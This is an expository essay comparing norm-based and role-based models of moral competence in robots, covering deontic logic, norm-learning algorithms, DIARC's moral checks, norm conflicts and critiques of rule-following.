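# Norm-Based and Role-Based Ethics as Models of Moral Competence in Robots

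## Moral competence, norms and roles

Moral competence in a robot is the ability to judge, decide, act and communicate in line with a moral system. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work and talk together, took up the term in the mid-2010s. Most of them have tried to base this ability on norms, which are rules that forbid, permit or require acts. A smaller group starts from roles, the positions that a robot and the people around it hold in relation to one another, such as teacher and student. The two approaches often lead a robot to the same decision, so their disagreement can be hard to locate.

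### Why a robot would need moral competence

In an interview with Brown University (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle listed situations that even a partly autonomous machine could face. A rescue robot hears two faint voices under earthquake rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and has to pick one to follow. A self-driving car's drunk owner wants to take the wheel because his child is having a seizure and must get to hospital. People will judge what the machine does in such situations by moral standards.

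Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, worked through one such case. A robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It has a duty to minimize the person's pain and a duty to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medicine. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot knows that the drug would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down and it cannot reach the supervisor. Giving the drug would break the rule about permission, but waiting would leave the person to suffer needlessly. A human carer would consider how bad the pain was, might decide to ignore the rule, and would have a justification ready for the supervisor afterwards, but a robot that only follows pre-defined rules can do none of this.

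Scheutz and Malle also hold that such cases turn up everywhere, because any decision that affects several people can become one in which every choice harms somebody if the consequences of the options change. That argument establishes that dilemmas *can* arise anywhere, but not how often they do, and a robot that mops corridors may go years without one. The case for moral competence doesn't really depend on frequent dilemmas, though. A robot that takes orders has the much more ordinary problem of telling a bad order from a good one. Briggs, Williams and colleagues start from this problem in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2021). They argue that a robot that understands language will sooner or later receive a command that violates a norm and could hurt someone, and that it must be able to reject it.

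In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that people read a robot's replies as a sign of what it condones. If a robot lets a racist remark pass, or fails to refuse an improper order, listeners may conclude that it sees nothing wrong, and their own standards may slip. The paper cites experiments in which even a robot's request for clarification had this effect. The authors had GPT-2 in mind, a text generator that in their opinion produced plausible sentences without regard for truth. But their concern about influence also applies to truthful robots, which can still give the wrong impression by what they let pass.

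### The four components

Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divided human moral competence into four broad components and asked how engineers could equip a machine with each. The care robot can serve as the example throughout:

1. A system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them. The robot stores the rule that medicine requires the supervisor's permission, and it can use the word "permission" correctly.
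2. Moral cognition and affect, meaning the capacity to judge events against the norms and respond to violations. The robot sees a visitor pocket the patient's tablets and classes the act as theft.
3. Moral decision making and action. With the supervisor out of reach, the robot chooses between giving the painkiller and waiting.
4. Moral communication. The robot later explains to the supervisor why it gave the drug without permission.

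Scheutz and Malle want "affect" in a robot partly for the practical reason that a robot with a model of how people feel about violations can better predict what they will expect of it, such as a justification.

In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots* (2019), the philosopher André Schmiljun objects to treating moral competence as a list of components. He follows the psychologist Georg Lind, who defines it as the ability to settle conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thought and discussion instead of violence and deceit. Schmiljun argues that talk of components makes this ability look like a set of separate objects that a designer can include or leave out, and Malle did write that robots might have some competences and lack others. Schmiljun would also add moral orientation, the principles that a person actually prefers, which he counts as the affective side of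 morality. His objection has some force for people, in whom judgement and action are hard to separate, but the two are already separate in robots. An engineer can build a robot that refuses forbidden acts but cannot explain why, and a list of components is a reasonable way to keep track of what is missing.

### Norms and deontic operators

In this research, a norm is a rule shared in a community that an act is forbidden, permitted or obligatory in given conditions. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a rule as shared if enough people in the community follow it and enough demand that others follow it. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of others. The definition does not mention punishment, because a rule can be a norm even if nobody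 has ever had to enforce it. Values such as fairness or dignity apply to many acts and settings, while a norm specifies what to do in a particular setting.

To put a norm into software, a designer has to mark which kind it is. The mark is the deontic operator: O for obligatory, P for permitted, F for forbidden. It comes from deontic logic, which Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) describe as the field of logic concerned with concepts like obligation, permission and prohibition. In this notation the care robot has two norms:

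no permission → O(do not give the drug)

patient in pain → O(give the drug)

Both conditions hold, so the robot ought to give the drug and ought not to give it, and it cannot do both. Scheutz and Malle point out that this becomes a logical contradiction only if the designer adds a further principle, such as Kant's dictum that "ought" implies "can". The same dictum might also resolve the conflict. The robot cannot obtain permission, so it has no duty to obtain it and may give the drug, keeping a record of the reasoning to show the supervisor later.

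### Three things called "norm-based"

Writers on robot ethics use "norm-based" to describe a philosophical theory, a psychological account of communities, and a way of programming. A robot could be norm-based in one of these senses but not the others.

Deontology is the family of ethical theories that judge acts by whether they conform to duties or rules. A deontologist who thinks theft is wrong thinks it is wrong everywhere, even in a town where everybody steals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) places deontology among the theories of which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, and contrasts it with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Virtue ethics instead concerns what kind of person one should be, and holds that people acquire good character through habit and practice.

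Norms, as Malle and colleagues define them, are facts about a community that researchers find by observing people and asking them questions. They may be trivial, like queuing for coffee, or unjust. A town could follow and enforce a rule that any deontologist would condemn, and it would still be a norm by Malle and colleagues' definition. Norms can also conflict. Scheutz and Malle describe human norms, values and principles as forming a "partially inconsistent network of obligations", which differs from Kant's view of morality.

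In programming, "norm-based" means only that the software checks acts against stored rules. Scheutz and Malle took a first step toward this in DIARC, a software architecture for robots, by adding a list of impermissible actions. Before each step of a script, the software checks whether the step is on the list and, if it is, looks for a permitted alternative. If there is none and the robot has a moral reasoning module, the software uses it to assess whether refusing would be worse than breaking the rule. The script fails unless the module recommends overriding the rule. The procedure is the same whoever writes the list, whether a Kantian, a hospital's lawyers, or a consequentialist who has worked out which acts usually end badly.

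Researchers do not always distinguish these meanings. Wen (2021), in *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition*, describes Malle and Scheutz's framework as explicitly grounded only in norm-based ethical theories, and gives deontology as the example. The framework does centre on norms, and other researchers' software often represents norms with deontic operators. But under the definition that Malle and Scheutz later gave with Paul Bello, norms get their authority from what a community does and demands, not from a universal principle. An objection to Kant may therefore not apply to the psychological account. Similarly, evidence that norms vary from place to place does not count against a program that can load a different list of norms.

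### Roles, role obligations and role norms

A role is a position that a person or robot holds, usually in relation to someone else, such as teacher to student, nurse to patient or friend to friend. A role obligation is a duty that someone has because of their role. The philosopher Michael Hardimon defined the term more narrowly in 1994, as *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2012) explains. In his definition, the duty attaches to an institutional role, the role's function determines what the duty is, and the role itself makes the duty binding. For example, a teacher has to mark fairly because she is a teacher and honest marking is part of a teacher's function. Hardimon thought such duties were central to morality, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Friendship fits his definition awkwardly because no institution defines a friend's function, so robot researchers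 who include friendship among the roles are using the wider sense.

Philosophers disagree about how a role changes what its holder may do. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, distinguishes three models, and the case of a teacher whose desperate student begs for the exam answers shows how they differ. On the balancing model, her duty as a teacher is one more reason to weigh against her pity. On the shielding model, teaching has its own moral code, which blocks reasons from outside it, so her pity has no force. Russell defends the filtering model, on which a role admits some considerations and excludes others. For example, the student's illness might count in favour of a later exam date, while the teacher's fondness for him would not count at all.

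A role norm is a norm that applies only when the actor and the person affected stand in a stated role relationship. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, gave it a form that a computer can use:

context ∧ relationship(*a*, *b*, role of *a*, role of *b*) ⇒ deontic operator (act)

Their example is the rule that a teacher should not give a student answers during an exam. The context is that *b* is taking an exam, the relationship is that *a* is *b*'s teacher, the operator is F and the act is giving the answer. The rule no longer applies once the exam is over, and it doesn't apply to someone who isn't *b*'s teacher, such as a cleaner, although another rule might.

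The formula still contains a deontic operator, so a robot that uses it is norm-based in the programming sense. Malle and colleagues count the robot's own role and the roles of the people present as part of the context. Either side could therefore write down the exam rule, and the two versions might run identically. The two sides would disagree about why the rule binds anyone. Role ethics is the family of views on which all or many moral duties come from roles and relationships. Robot researchers mostly draw on Confucian role ethics, which holds that persons consist of the roles they live.

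Wen, Han, Williams and Zhu were all at the Colorado School of Mines when they wrote these papers. They and their collaborators have produced much of the role-based work and most of the experiments that compare it with norms, so agreement among their papers is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected laboratories would be. Researchers from the two approaches have also worked together, as when Tom Williams and Matthias Scheutz co-wrote the paper on robots that say no.

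### The unattended wallet

Williams and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two possible replies from a robot asked to fetch a wallet left unattended on a nearby desk. In the first, the robot refuses because this would be stealing, "and stealing is wrong". In the second, it refuses because the wallet belongs to its friend Sean, and a good friend would not take it. Williams and colleagues read the first reply as Kantian, an appeal to a rule that binds everyone whatever the consequences. But "stealing is wrong" could equally describe what the people in the building expect of one another.

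Both robots refuse, and the wallet stays on the desk. If verdicts were all that mattered, there would be little here to argue about.

The two reasons don't always cover the same cases. If the wallet belonged to a stranger, taking it would still be stealing, but the robot could no longer appeal to friendship. A designer who relies on roles would have to find another role that covers the case, perhaps the robot's position as an employee of the building. If Sean had sent the person to get his wallet, neither objection would apply, because fetching it would not be theft and would be just what a good friend would do. Sometimes a role covers a case that general norms don't. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, a person asks a robot to make sure that Alex doesn't find out about a meeting, and the robot declines because Alex is its friend and a good friend should not hide information from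 another. Few communities have a general norm against keeping a meeting quiet, so a robot with only general norms might well agree to do it.

The replies may also affect the listener differently. If the robot says that stealing is wrong, it states a rule that applies to the listener as much as to itself. The reply about Sean tells the listener about the robot's friendship, which may or may not lead him to think about what he owes to the people around him. Experiments would have to test which reply makes people more honest or more irritated.

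Such experiments measure how the two refusals affect listeners, but they cannot show which kind of reasoning a designer should build. Williams and colleagues note that a robot's reasoning and its speech are independent. A machine with no representation of friendship could still produce the sentence about Sean, and a machine that reasons entirely from roles could say that stealing is wrong. They allow that a designer might do this on purpose, if one theory turned out to suit reasoning and another persuasion, but the robot's stated reasons would then not be its real ones.

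## Robots that reason from norms

A robot that stores its norms explicitly can use the same norm to make a decision and to explain it. If it holds the rule that nobody in the office takes another person's property, it can refuse a command to fetch Sean's wallet and cite that rule, which is the actual reason it refused. Supporters of norms also argue that human moral judgement is based on norms, and that engineers can inspect a robot's norms before it acts.

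### Why start from norms

Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, argue that people assess moral behaviour against norms, so a robot without a system of norms could not be morally competent. On this view, decisions and judgements become moral because they rely on norms. A robot choosing between two corridors is only navigating, but if one corridor runs past sleeping patients and there is a rule about quiet, the choice is also a moral one.

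Part of this argument depends on how "norm" is defined. A role ethicist could reply that the standard is what a good nurse or a good friend would do. If that standard also counts as a norm, the claim is true but rules out very little, so the argument has to rely more on the psychological evidence.

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked some of them to type what people are allowed to do there. For the library, 84% wrote "reading" and 68% "studying". Another 360 people then judged lists of actions. They accepted 97.2% of the permitted actions that earlier participants had named most often for that scene, usually in about a second, but only 66.1% of actions from other scenes' lists.

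So people share a good deal of knowledge about what is allowed where, and it comes to mind quickly. The study doesn't show that they use this knowledge when they make moral judgements. Its questions were about permissions, and knowing that one may read in a library takes little moral competence.

The argument from inspection depends less on psychology. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, distinguish two ways to justify trust in software. Engineers can run it on test cases, or they can prove that it will behave as intended, which requires explicit rules. A robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case, which is serious if that case involves a patient on life support.

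Explicit rules also help a robot explain its actions. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot which learns only from rewards or by imitation can report that an action is the best one, but not why. The action might follow a norm, or it might be a habit the robot picked up from the people it watched. Such a robot also cannot notice that two norms conflict, because it has no norms to compare.

### How context brings norms to mind

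In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed four properties of the human norm system. People learn norms flexibly, even though all norms share a general logical format. They store norms in an organised structure, the context activates the relevant ones, and people keep updating their norms.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, wrote the format down as a list of five items:

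N = ⟨S, C, A, D*f*, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator, with a force *f* that measures how strongly people demand the action of one another, and P is the extent to which they comply. Force can run from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription (a norm that requires an act). For example, a hospital's norm against shouting in patients' rooms might have the ward staff as S, a patient's room as C, shouting as A and a force of −0.8.

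The scale replaces the three operators O, P and F with degrees. English already has words for these degrees, and people largely agree on their order. For example, "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". Force and compliance need separate entries because people sometimes keep demanding something of one another after many of them have stopped doing it.

A robot, like a person, may also be wrong about its community's norms. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* allows for an "illusory norm", which someone follows because they wrongly believe that others follow and expect it.

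There are two models of how a context activates its norms. In the first, the robot collects features such as a bed, a monitor and a drip stand, concludes that it is in a patient's room, and loads the norms for patients' rooms. In the second, each feature activates its own norms. A sleeping person activates the norm of being quiet and someone else's phone activates the norm of leaving it alone, so the robot never has to decide what kind of place it is in. At a birthday party on a hospital ward, a robot built on the first model would have to classify the scene as a party or a ward, while a robot built on the second would activate both sets of norms and have to deal with the conflicts. Malle and colleagues leave open which model is right, and suggest that the first few norms to become active could help the robot work out where it is.

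The experiments suggest that most norms belong to particular contexts. Malle and colleagues asked 80 people what one is supposed to do, or is not allowed to do, in eight scenes, and kept the ten most common answers of each type for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. In a second study, people recognised prescriptions faster than prohibitions.

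There is good reason not to read too much into these proportions. The scenes included a beach, a cave and a boardroom, which have little in common. A library and a bookshop would have had more in common. People asked about a library are also unlikely to spend their sixty seconds typing that one must not hit anybody, though that rule holds in all eight places. The method may therefore miss the general moral norms that matter most for safety.

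Still, the difference between prescriptions and prohibitions is useful for planning. Prohibitions are countless, and checking every possible action against all of them would take far too long. Malle and colleagues suggest planning mainly from the prescriptions for the current context, which are usually few. Prescriptions set the robot's goals, permissions leave existing goals in place, and prohibitions stop a goal if pursuing it would involve a forbidden act or outcome. If a command matches none of the robot's prescriptions, the robot can ask about it before acting.

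The 2020 chapter proposes a game for updating a robot's norms. Researchers first give a nurse-assistant robot a starting set of norms, which they collect from experiments, training manuals and interviews. The robot proposes a plan for a task, and people from the community correct it if it has mistaken the context, left out a norm, or given a norm the wrong force. For example, if the robot plans to walk into a patient's room because the door is open, a teacher may say that it should announce itself first. The robot then raises the force of that norm without deleting the one about open doors. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot can learn about prohibitions by breaking them without hurting anyone. At the time, Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the model.

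### Proving that an act is permissible

The psychological work describes what norms are like. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello propose a way for robots to use them, in which a robot should act only when it can prove, in a deontic logic chosen by people, that the act is permissible.

The designers start with an ethical code in English, such as the rules of a hospital. They translate the code into logical formulas and add others for general facts, like the order of events in time, and for local facts, like the floor plan. Software then tries to prove whether an act is permissible. If it can't, the robot suspends the act until human overseers have worked out the answer. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favour any one ethical theory. A hospital could use a utilitarian code for painkiller doses and a deontological code for mercy killing.

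Their worked example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support whom the doctors expect to recover. The other looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. The first robot could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and the second could delay the drug to save money. The overseers have four codes to choose from:

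- a harsh utilitarian code, which obliges the first robot to switch off the life support;
- an extended harsh code, which also obliges the second robot to delay the drug;
- an ordinary code, which obliges the second robot not to delay the drug;
- an extended ordinary code, which also obliges the first robot to keep the life support on.

The overseers check whether each code provably leads to the best outcome, in which both patients get their treatment. Only the extended ordinary code does. The two harsh codes fail for obvious reasons. Nothing in the ordinary code is wrong, but it doesn't mention life support, so nobody can prove that the first robot will leave the machine on. A robot with this code might behave well through months of testing, whereas attempting the proof exposes the gap immediately.

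The guarantee holds only if the robots carry out their most stringent obligations and the description of the ward is accurate, both of which the proof assumes. If a camera error leads a robot to confuse the two patients, the robot could produce a valid proof that the wrong act is permissible. Formal proof prevents mistakes in reasoning, but not in perception or in the translation of the code.

Human wrongdoing creates a further difficulty, which Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In the notation of deontic operators, it runs:

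1. O(Jones operates)
2. O(if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he will)
3. If Jones does not operate, O(he does not tell the patient that he will)
4. Jones does not operate.

In standard deontic logic, the first two lines imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic also has an axiom that nobody ought both to do a thing and not to do it, so the four lines contradict each other. Yet they describe an ordinary situation, in which a surgeon has failed to do his duty, and a hospital robot needs to be able to cope with it. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them for machines. They were less worried about speed, because they estimated that a typical domain would need no more than about four million formulas, which software of the time could already search quickly enough.

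### Learning norms from uncertain evidence

Nobody can write down all the norms a robot needs in advance, so it would have to learn some from the people around it, as a newcomer does. Malle and colleagues divide the evidence it could learn from into explicit instruction, people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval from others.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to what the norms are. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and queue for it, but only the queuing is a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, since a person who obeys one usually does nothing visible. A robot that watches a classroom without knowing people's roles may also conclude that the teacher keeps breaking rules that apply only to the students.

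People can separate norms from desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models this as an inference about hidden causes. An observer treats a norm as a constraint shared by different people in the same setting, and a desire as specific to an individual. The model predicted people's inferences very well in the two scenarios the researchers tested.

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle focused on how sure a robot should be of a norm it has learned. They attach an interval [α, β] to each norm, where α is the support for the norm and β is one minus the support against it. The gap between α and β is the robot's ignorance. A robot gives a norm [1, 1] if it is certain of it and [0, 1] if it knows nothing about it. The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that lets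 a reasoner leave part of its belief uncommitted.

With every new piece of evidence, the robot takes a weighted average:

new α = *p*₁ × old α + *p*₂ × α from the new evidence

It does the same for β, and the two weights add up to 1. Suppose a robot enters a library with no idea whether talking is permitted, and *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.1. In this simplified case, every source gives a clear yes or no.

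- Before any evidence, the interval is [0, 1].
- The first source indicates that talking is permitted. The lower end becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the upper end stays at 1, which gives [0.10, 1.00].
- The second indicates that it is not. Both ends shrink by a tenth, to [0.09, 0.90].
- The third also indicates that it is not, which gives [0.08, 0.81].

The robot now leans slightly against talking and remains very unsure, as it should after three observations.

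Sarathy and colleagues tested the full algorithm on answers from their picture studies, treating each person's answers as an observation. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway. The table gives some of the agents' final intervals for the norm that an action is permitted.

| Action and place | Share of people who said it was permitted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
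|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, library | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking, library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

Agent 1's intervals for reading and talking in the library are both 0.37 wide, although everyone agreed about reading and people were split over talking. The width depends on how much evidence the agent has seen, and disagreement only moves the interval towards the middle. A designer can therefore tell whether a community is divided or the agent lacks data. For example, Agent 1 has plenty of evidence that people disagree about talking in libraries, but no evidence about computers in boardrooms.

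Agent 2's results are more worrying because a robot like this would be more confident than Agent 1 but wrong. Agent 2 was unsure of its location, so it counted what it saw near the doorway as evidence about both rooms. The extra data for each norm made its interval for talking in the library narrower than Agent 1's, but the true share of 0.42 lies outside that interval. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that such a robot could correct itself by comparing its intervals with human consensus figures or another agent's intervals. It would first have to suspect an error, and they left that problem for later work.

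Even an accurate interval does not settle whether the robot may talk. If a norm needs the support of a majority, Agent 1 cannot tell whether talking is allowed, since its interval runs from well below one half to well above it. Agent 2 would talk. The demonstration was also easier than real life because it covered only permissions and its "observations" were direct answers to the question of what is allowed. The algorithm therefore never had to work out whether someone was following a norm or just doing what they wanted.

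### When norms conflict

When a robot learns many norms, some of them will conflict. In standard deontic logic, if a robot ought to give a drug and also ought not to give it, it can derive an obligation to do anything at all. Logicians call this normative explosion.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid the problem by combining logic with planning under uncertainty. They write norms in linear temporal logic, whose operators for "always" and "eventually" can express a rule like "whenever the patient is in pain, eventually give relief". They model the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. The robot looks for the course of action with the lowest total penalty for violations. In Malle and colleagues' summary of the algorithm, the penalty is higher for breaking a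 stronger norm and for leaving a norm violated for longer.

The care robot from the previous section, cut off from its supervisor while its patient is in pain, shows how this could work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving the drug without permission carries a one-time penalty of 10, that every ten minutes of untreated pain adds a penalty of 3, and that the supervisor will approve the drug as soon as the robot gets through.

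If the connection has a 50% chance of returning in each ten-minute period, the robot can expect to wait two periods, for a total penalty of 6, so it should wait. If the chance is only 10%, the expected wait is ten periods and the penalty is 30, so it should give the drug now. The norms and their weights are the same in both cases. The decision depends on how likely the connection is to return, which a fixed ranking of the two norms could not have taken into account.

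The robot can also explain its action afterwards by referring to norms. For example, it can say that it broke the rule about permission because the patient would probably have suffered for over an hour. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), a related paper, lists among the advantages of norms in temporal logic that they are interpretable and can be carried over to new surroundings that share the same basic vocabulary.

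The method's performance on a real ward is unknown. Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated it in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task, where little is at stake and the probabilities are available. The result also depends heavily on the weights. If the unauthorised dose had been weighted 40 instead of 10, the robot would have waited in both cases.

Malle and colleagues would weight each norm by its force in the community and put the robot's practical goals on the same scale. "Be efficient" could be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3, which a stronger norm of politeness would outweigh. The robot would receive a penalty for violating a norm but no reward for complying, since otherwise it could accumulate endless rewards for things like not running people over. Malle and colleagues also allow for a threshold of force that determines when the robot has to consult a supervisor before trading one norm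 against another. That precaution is sensible in general, but it wouldn't help the care robot, which can't reach its supervisor.

### What DIARC checks before it acts

DIARC, the robot architecture in which Scheutz and Malle first placed a list of impermissible actions, has used several kinds of moral check. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes one that works by analogy. In one example, someone in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato with. The robot finds a knife, picks it up, and is about to approach the person from behind.

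Before each action, the software compares the situation with scenarios in its memory and retrieves the most similar ones. Here it retrieves three: an attacker surprises someone from behind with a baseball bat (similarity score 0.4465), somebody surprises a person with flowers (0.4285), and a cook carrying a hot saucepan warns the people he passes (0.2910). Because the attack is the closest match, the robot adds a spoken warning to its plan. The saucepan scenario then becomes the closest match, and since nobody in it does anything wrong, the robot proceeds.

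The robot behaves correctly without a rule about knives, which is attractive because no designer will think of every dangerous object. But the bat was a better match than the flowers by only 0.018. With a slightly different description of the kitchen, the robot might have matched the knife to the flowers instead and approached silently. Sarathy and colleagues presented the example as a proof of concept, but it is hard to see how anyone could certify a robot whose safety depended on so small a margin.

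By 2021 DIARC's list of forbidden things covered states as well as acts, so the software also stopped any act that would immediately bring about a forbidden state. Anyone can read such a list, and the robot can cite the entry that made it refuse. But the check covers only an act's immediate effects. Unlocking a medicine cabinet may be harmless in itself and cause no forbidden state right away, yet it may be the first step of a plan that ends with a visitor taking the tablets. Jackson and colleagues brought norms into the planning itself in work they presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2021. A robot that plans this way can reject the plan before it unlocks the cabinet, if its model of the world predicts what the visitor will do.

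### Rules in plain language

All these systems need someone to translate norms into a formal language. This seemed unavoidable in 2006. Using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as an example, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that one could not simply give a robot the laws in English and tell it to obey, because machines could not work directly with natural language.

Language models have removed that obstacle. Google DeepMind has produced "robot constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language for robots that run on such models. A benchmark named ASIMOV, available since 2025, tests how well the models judge what is safe and acceptable. Such a robot is norm-based in a looser sense than DIARC. Its rules are explicit, but the language model applies them, instead of a theorem prover or list look-up, by producing a judgement from the rules and a description of the scene.

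This helps with problems that the older systems could not solve. In 2019 Malle and colleagues considered it out of reach for a machine to recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what to whom and in what role. A model that can describe a scene in words can at least begin to recognise these relations, and its rules can use terms like "patient" or "private" without anyone first defining them in logic.

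However, only some of the arguments for norms still apply when the rules are written in English instead of formal logic. People can still inspect the rules, probably more easily than before, since nurses can read English and few can read temporal logic. But designers can no longer prove that the robot will follow the rules, because what counts as harm now depends on how the model interprets the word in each scene, and not on a definition they fixed in the code. They have to rely on testing instead, and a good benchmark score is the kind of evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues thought insufficient for a robot in intensive care.

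Explanations also become less certain. A language model that refuses to fetch the wallet can quote the rule against taking other people's property, but that doesn't prove the rule caused the refusal. In DIARC, an engineer can check which entry on the list stopped the action.

Research on formal norms has continued alongside work on language models. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) argues that artificial agents fundamentally lack social and moral competence. His example is Google Assistant, which does not know that it shouldn't tell him the weather while he is asleep. A designer could try to combine the two approaches by having a language model describe the scene and a formal checker apply the norms. The checker's verdicts could then be proved correct, but only relative to that description. If the description omitted the sleeping man, the checker would still allow the robot to wake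 him.

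## Where norm-based theories fall short

If a voice assistant reads the weather aloud to a sleeping man, its designer can add a rule about sleeping people, but critics of norm-based ethics doubt that the designer would ever finish adding such rules. They also object that people can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose, and that rules overlook relationships, assume people are self-interested, and don't teach anyone how to become good. Philosophers aimed several of these criticisms at deontology. Some of the criticisms don't apply to the psychological account of norms, and some apply only to particular programs.

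### Too many contexts

The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised the problem of context in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). Wen uses her words to argue that norm-based theories struggle with the "constant flux, contextual variety, and increasingly opaque horizon" of new technologies. In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) apply the same objection to robots that work among people. They count consequentialism as a rule-based theory too, since it judges every act by the principle of utility.

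The worry is reasonable because each yes-or-no feature a robot tracks doubles the number of possible contexts. Suppose a hospital robot tracks ten such features, such as whether anyone is asleep, whether a visitor is present and whether an alarm is ringing. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. A designer who wanted to specify in advance whether each of 50 actions was allowed in each context would have to give 51,200 verdicts. With twenty features, there are more than a million contexts.

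People don't write a separate norm for each context, though. A norm mentions only a few relevant features and applies regardless of the others. With ten binary features, "If someone is asleep, be quiet" covers 512 of the 1,024 possible contexts, or 256 if it has an exception for a ringing alarm. In general, a norm that mentions *k* out of *n* binary features covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ contexts, so a few dozen short norms can replace most of a table that lists every context separately. If the context also activates the relevant norms, as Malle and colleagues propose, the robot doesn't have to search the whole list each time.

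The reply works well as long as the features don't interact much. Ten norms form 45 pairs, and any pair can conflict. For example, a robot should keep quiet near a sleeping patient but speak up when a visitor who is hard of hearing asks for directions. Weights can settle many such conflicts without a separate rule for each, but only if the same weights give sensible results everywhere. The exceptions multiply much more slowly than the first calculation suggests, but the designer still can't predict which combinations will need one.

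New technology adds a different difficulty, because the feature that matters may not be on the list. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) describes a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped at a crossing, in the middle of the ramp between road and pavement, and blocked a person in a wheelchair from getting across. Before pavement robots existed, nobody needed a norm about where they should wait.

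Most people would see at once that the robot should have moved, because they already hold a norm against blocking someone's only way out. A robot with a fixed list of norms can't extend one to a new case, so Vallor's objection is a serious one for such programs. It is weaker against the psychological account, in which people keep updating their norms and a robot can learn the new ones, although perhaps only after somebody has been stuck in the road. Kant's deontological principle is general enough to cover pavement robots, but someone has to notice the wheelchair before it can be applied, and a role-based robot would have to notice it too.

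### When following the rule misses the point

The delivery robot's mistake was to follow the rule about waiting for the light in a place where waiting defeated the purpose of orderly crossings. Arnold and Scheutz say such behaviour misses the "spirit" of a norm, by which they mean the often unstated reasons and priorities that people use to decide how to follow the norm when circumstances change. Scheutz is one of the main advocates of norms in robots, so he makes this criticism as someone who wants the approach to succeed.

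The examples of people violating the spirit of a norm are mostly small irritations. A moderator asks a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking, and when she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut. A shopper takes twelve giant crates through the lane for twelve items or fewer. Neither has broken a rule, and nobody will fine them, but the people nearby roll their eyes and trust them less. The spirit of a norm is hard to learn because open blame, the usual signal of a violation, is often missing.

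Adding detail to the rule doesn't always help. One example is the norm of paying before leaving a shop. Shops have different layouts and ways of paying, and a clerk may set up a checkout counter outside the door, so that a customer who leaves without having paid is doing what the clerk wants. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the cases overlap in various ways without all sharing a single feature. The boundaries of a context can also move. When an ambulance crew carries a patient out of a library and through a bookshop, people in both places make way, but an electrician in the middle of a critical repair should carry on working.

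The five-item format that Malle and colleagues proposed for norms has no entry for a norm's purpose. A robot could represent exactly how strongly quiet is required near sleeping patients on a ward without recording that the quiet is meant to let them rest. If a patient stopped breathing, the robot might therefore stay quiet while seeking help.

A designer could add a sixth entry for the rule's purpose, and let the robot depart from the rule when following it would defeat that purpose. But people can give bad reasons to a robot that listens to reasons for making exceptions. Arnold and Scheutz cite the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who in 1957 described how delinquents excuse what they do, for instance by saying that nobody got hurt or that they had a higher loyalty. A visitor who wants the medicine cabinet open could try the same arguments on a robot, though they wouldn't work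 on one that followed the rule to the letter. Arnold and Scheutz would limit what each robot may reason about, so that a grocery robot never considers medical protocols. That is sensible, but the limit is itself a norm and will sometimes need exceptions too, such as when someone faints in the grocery store.

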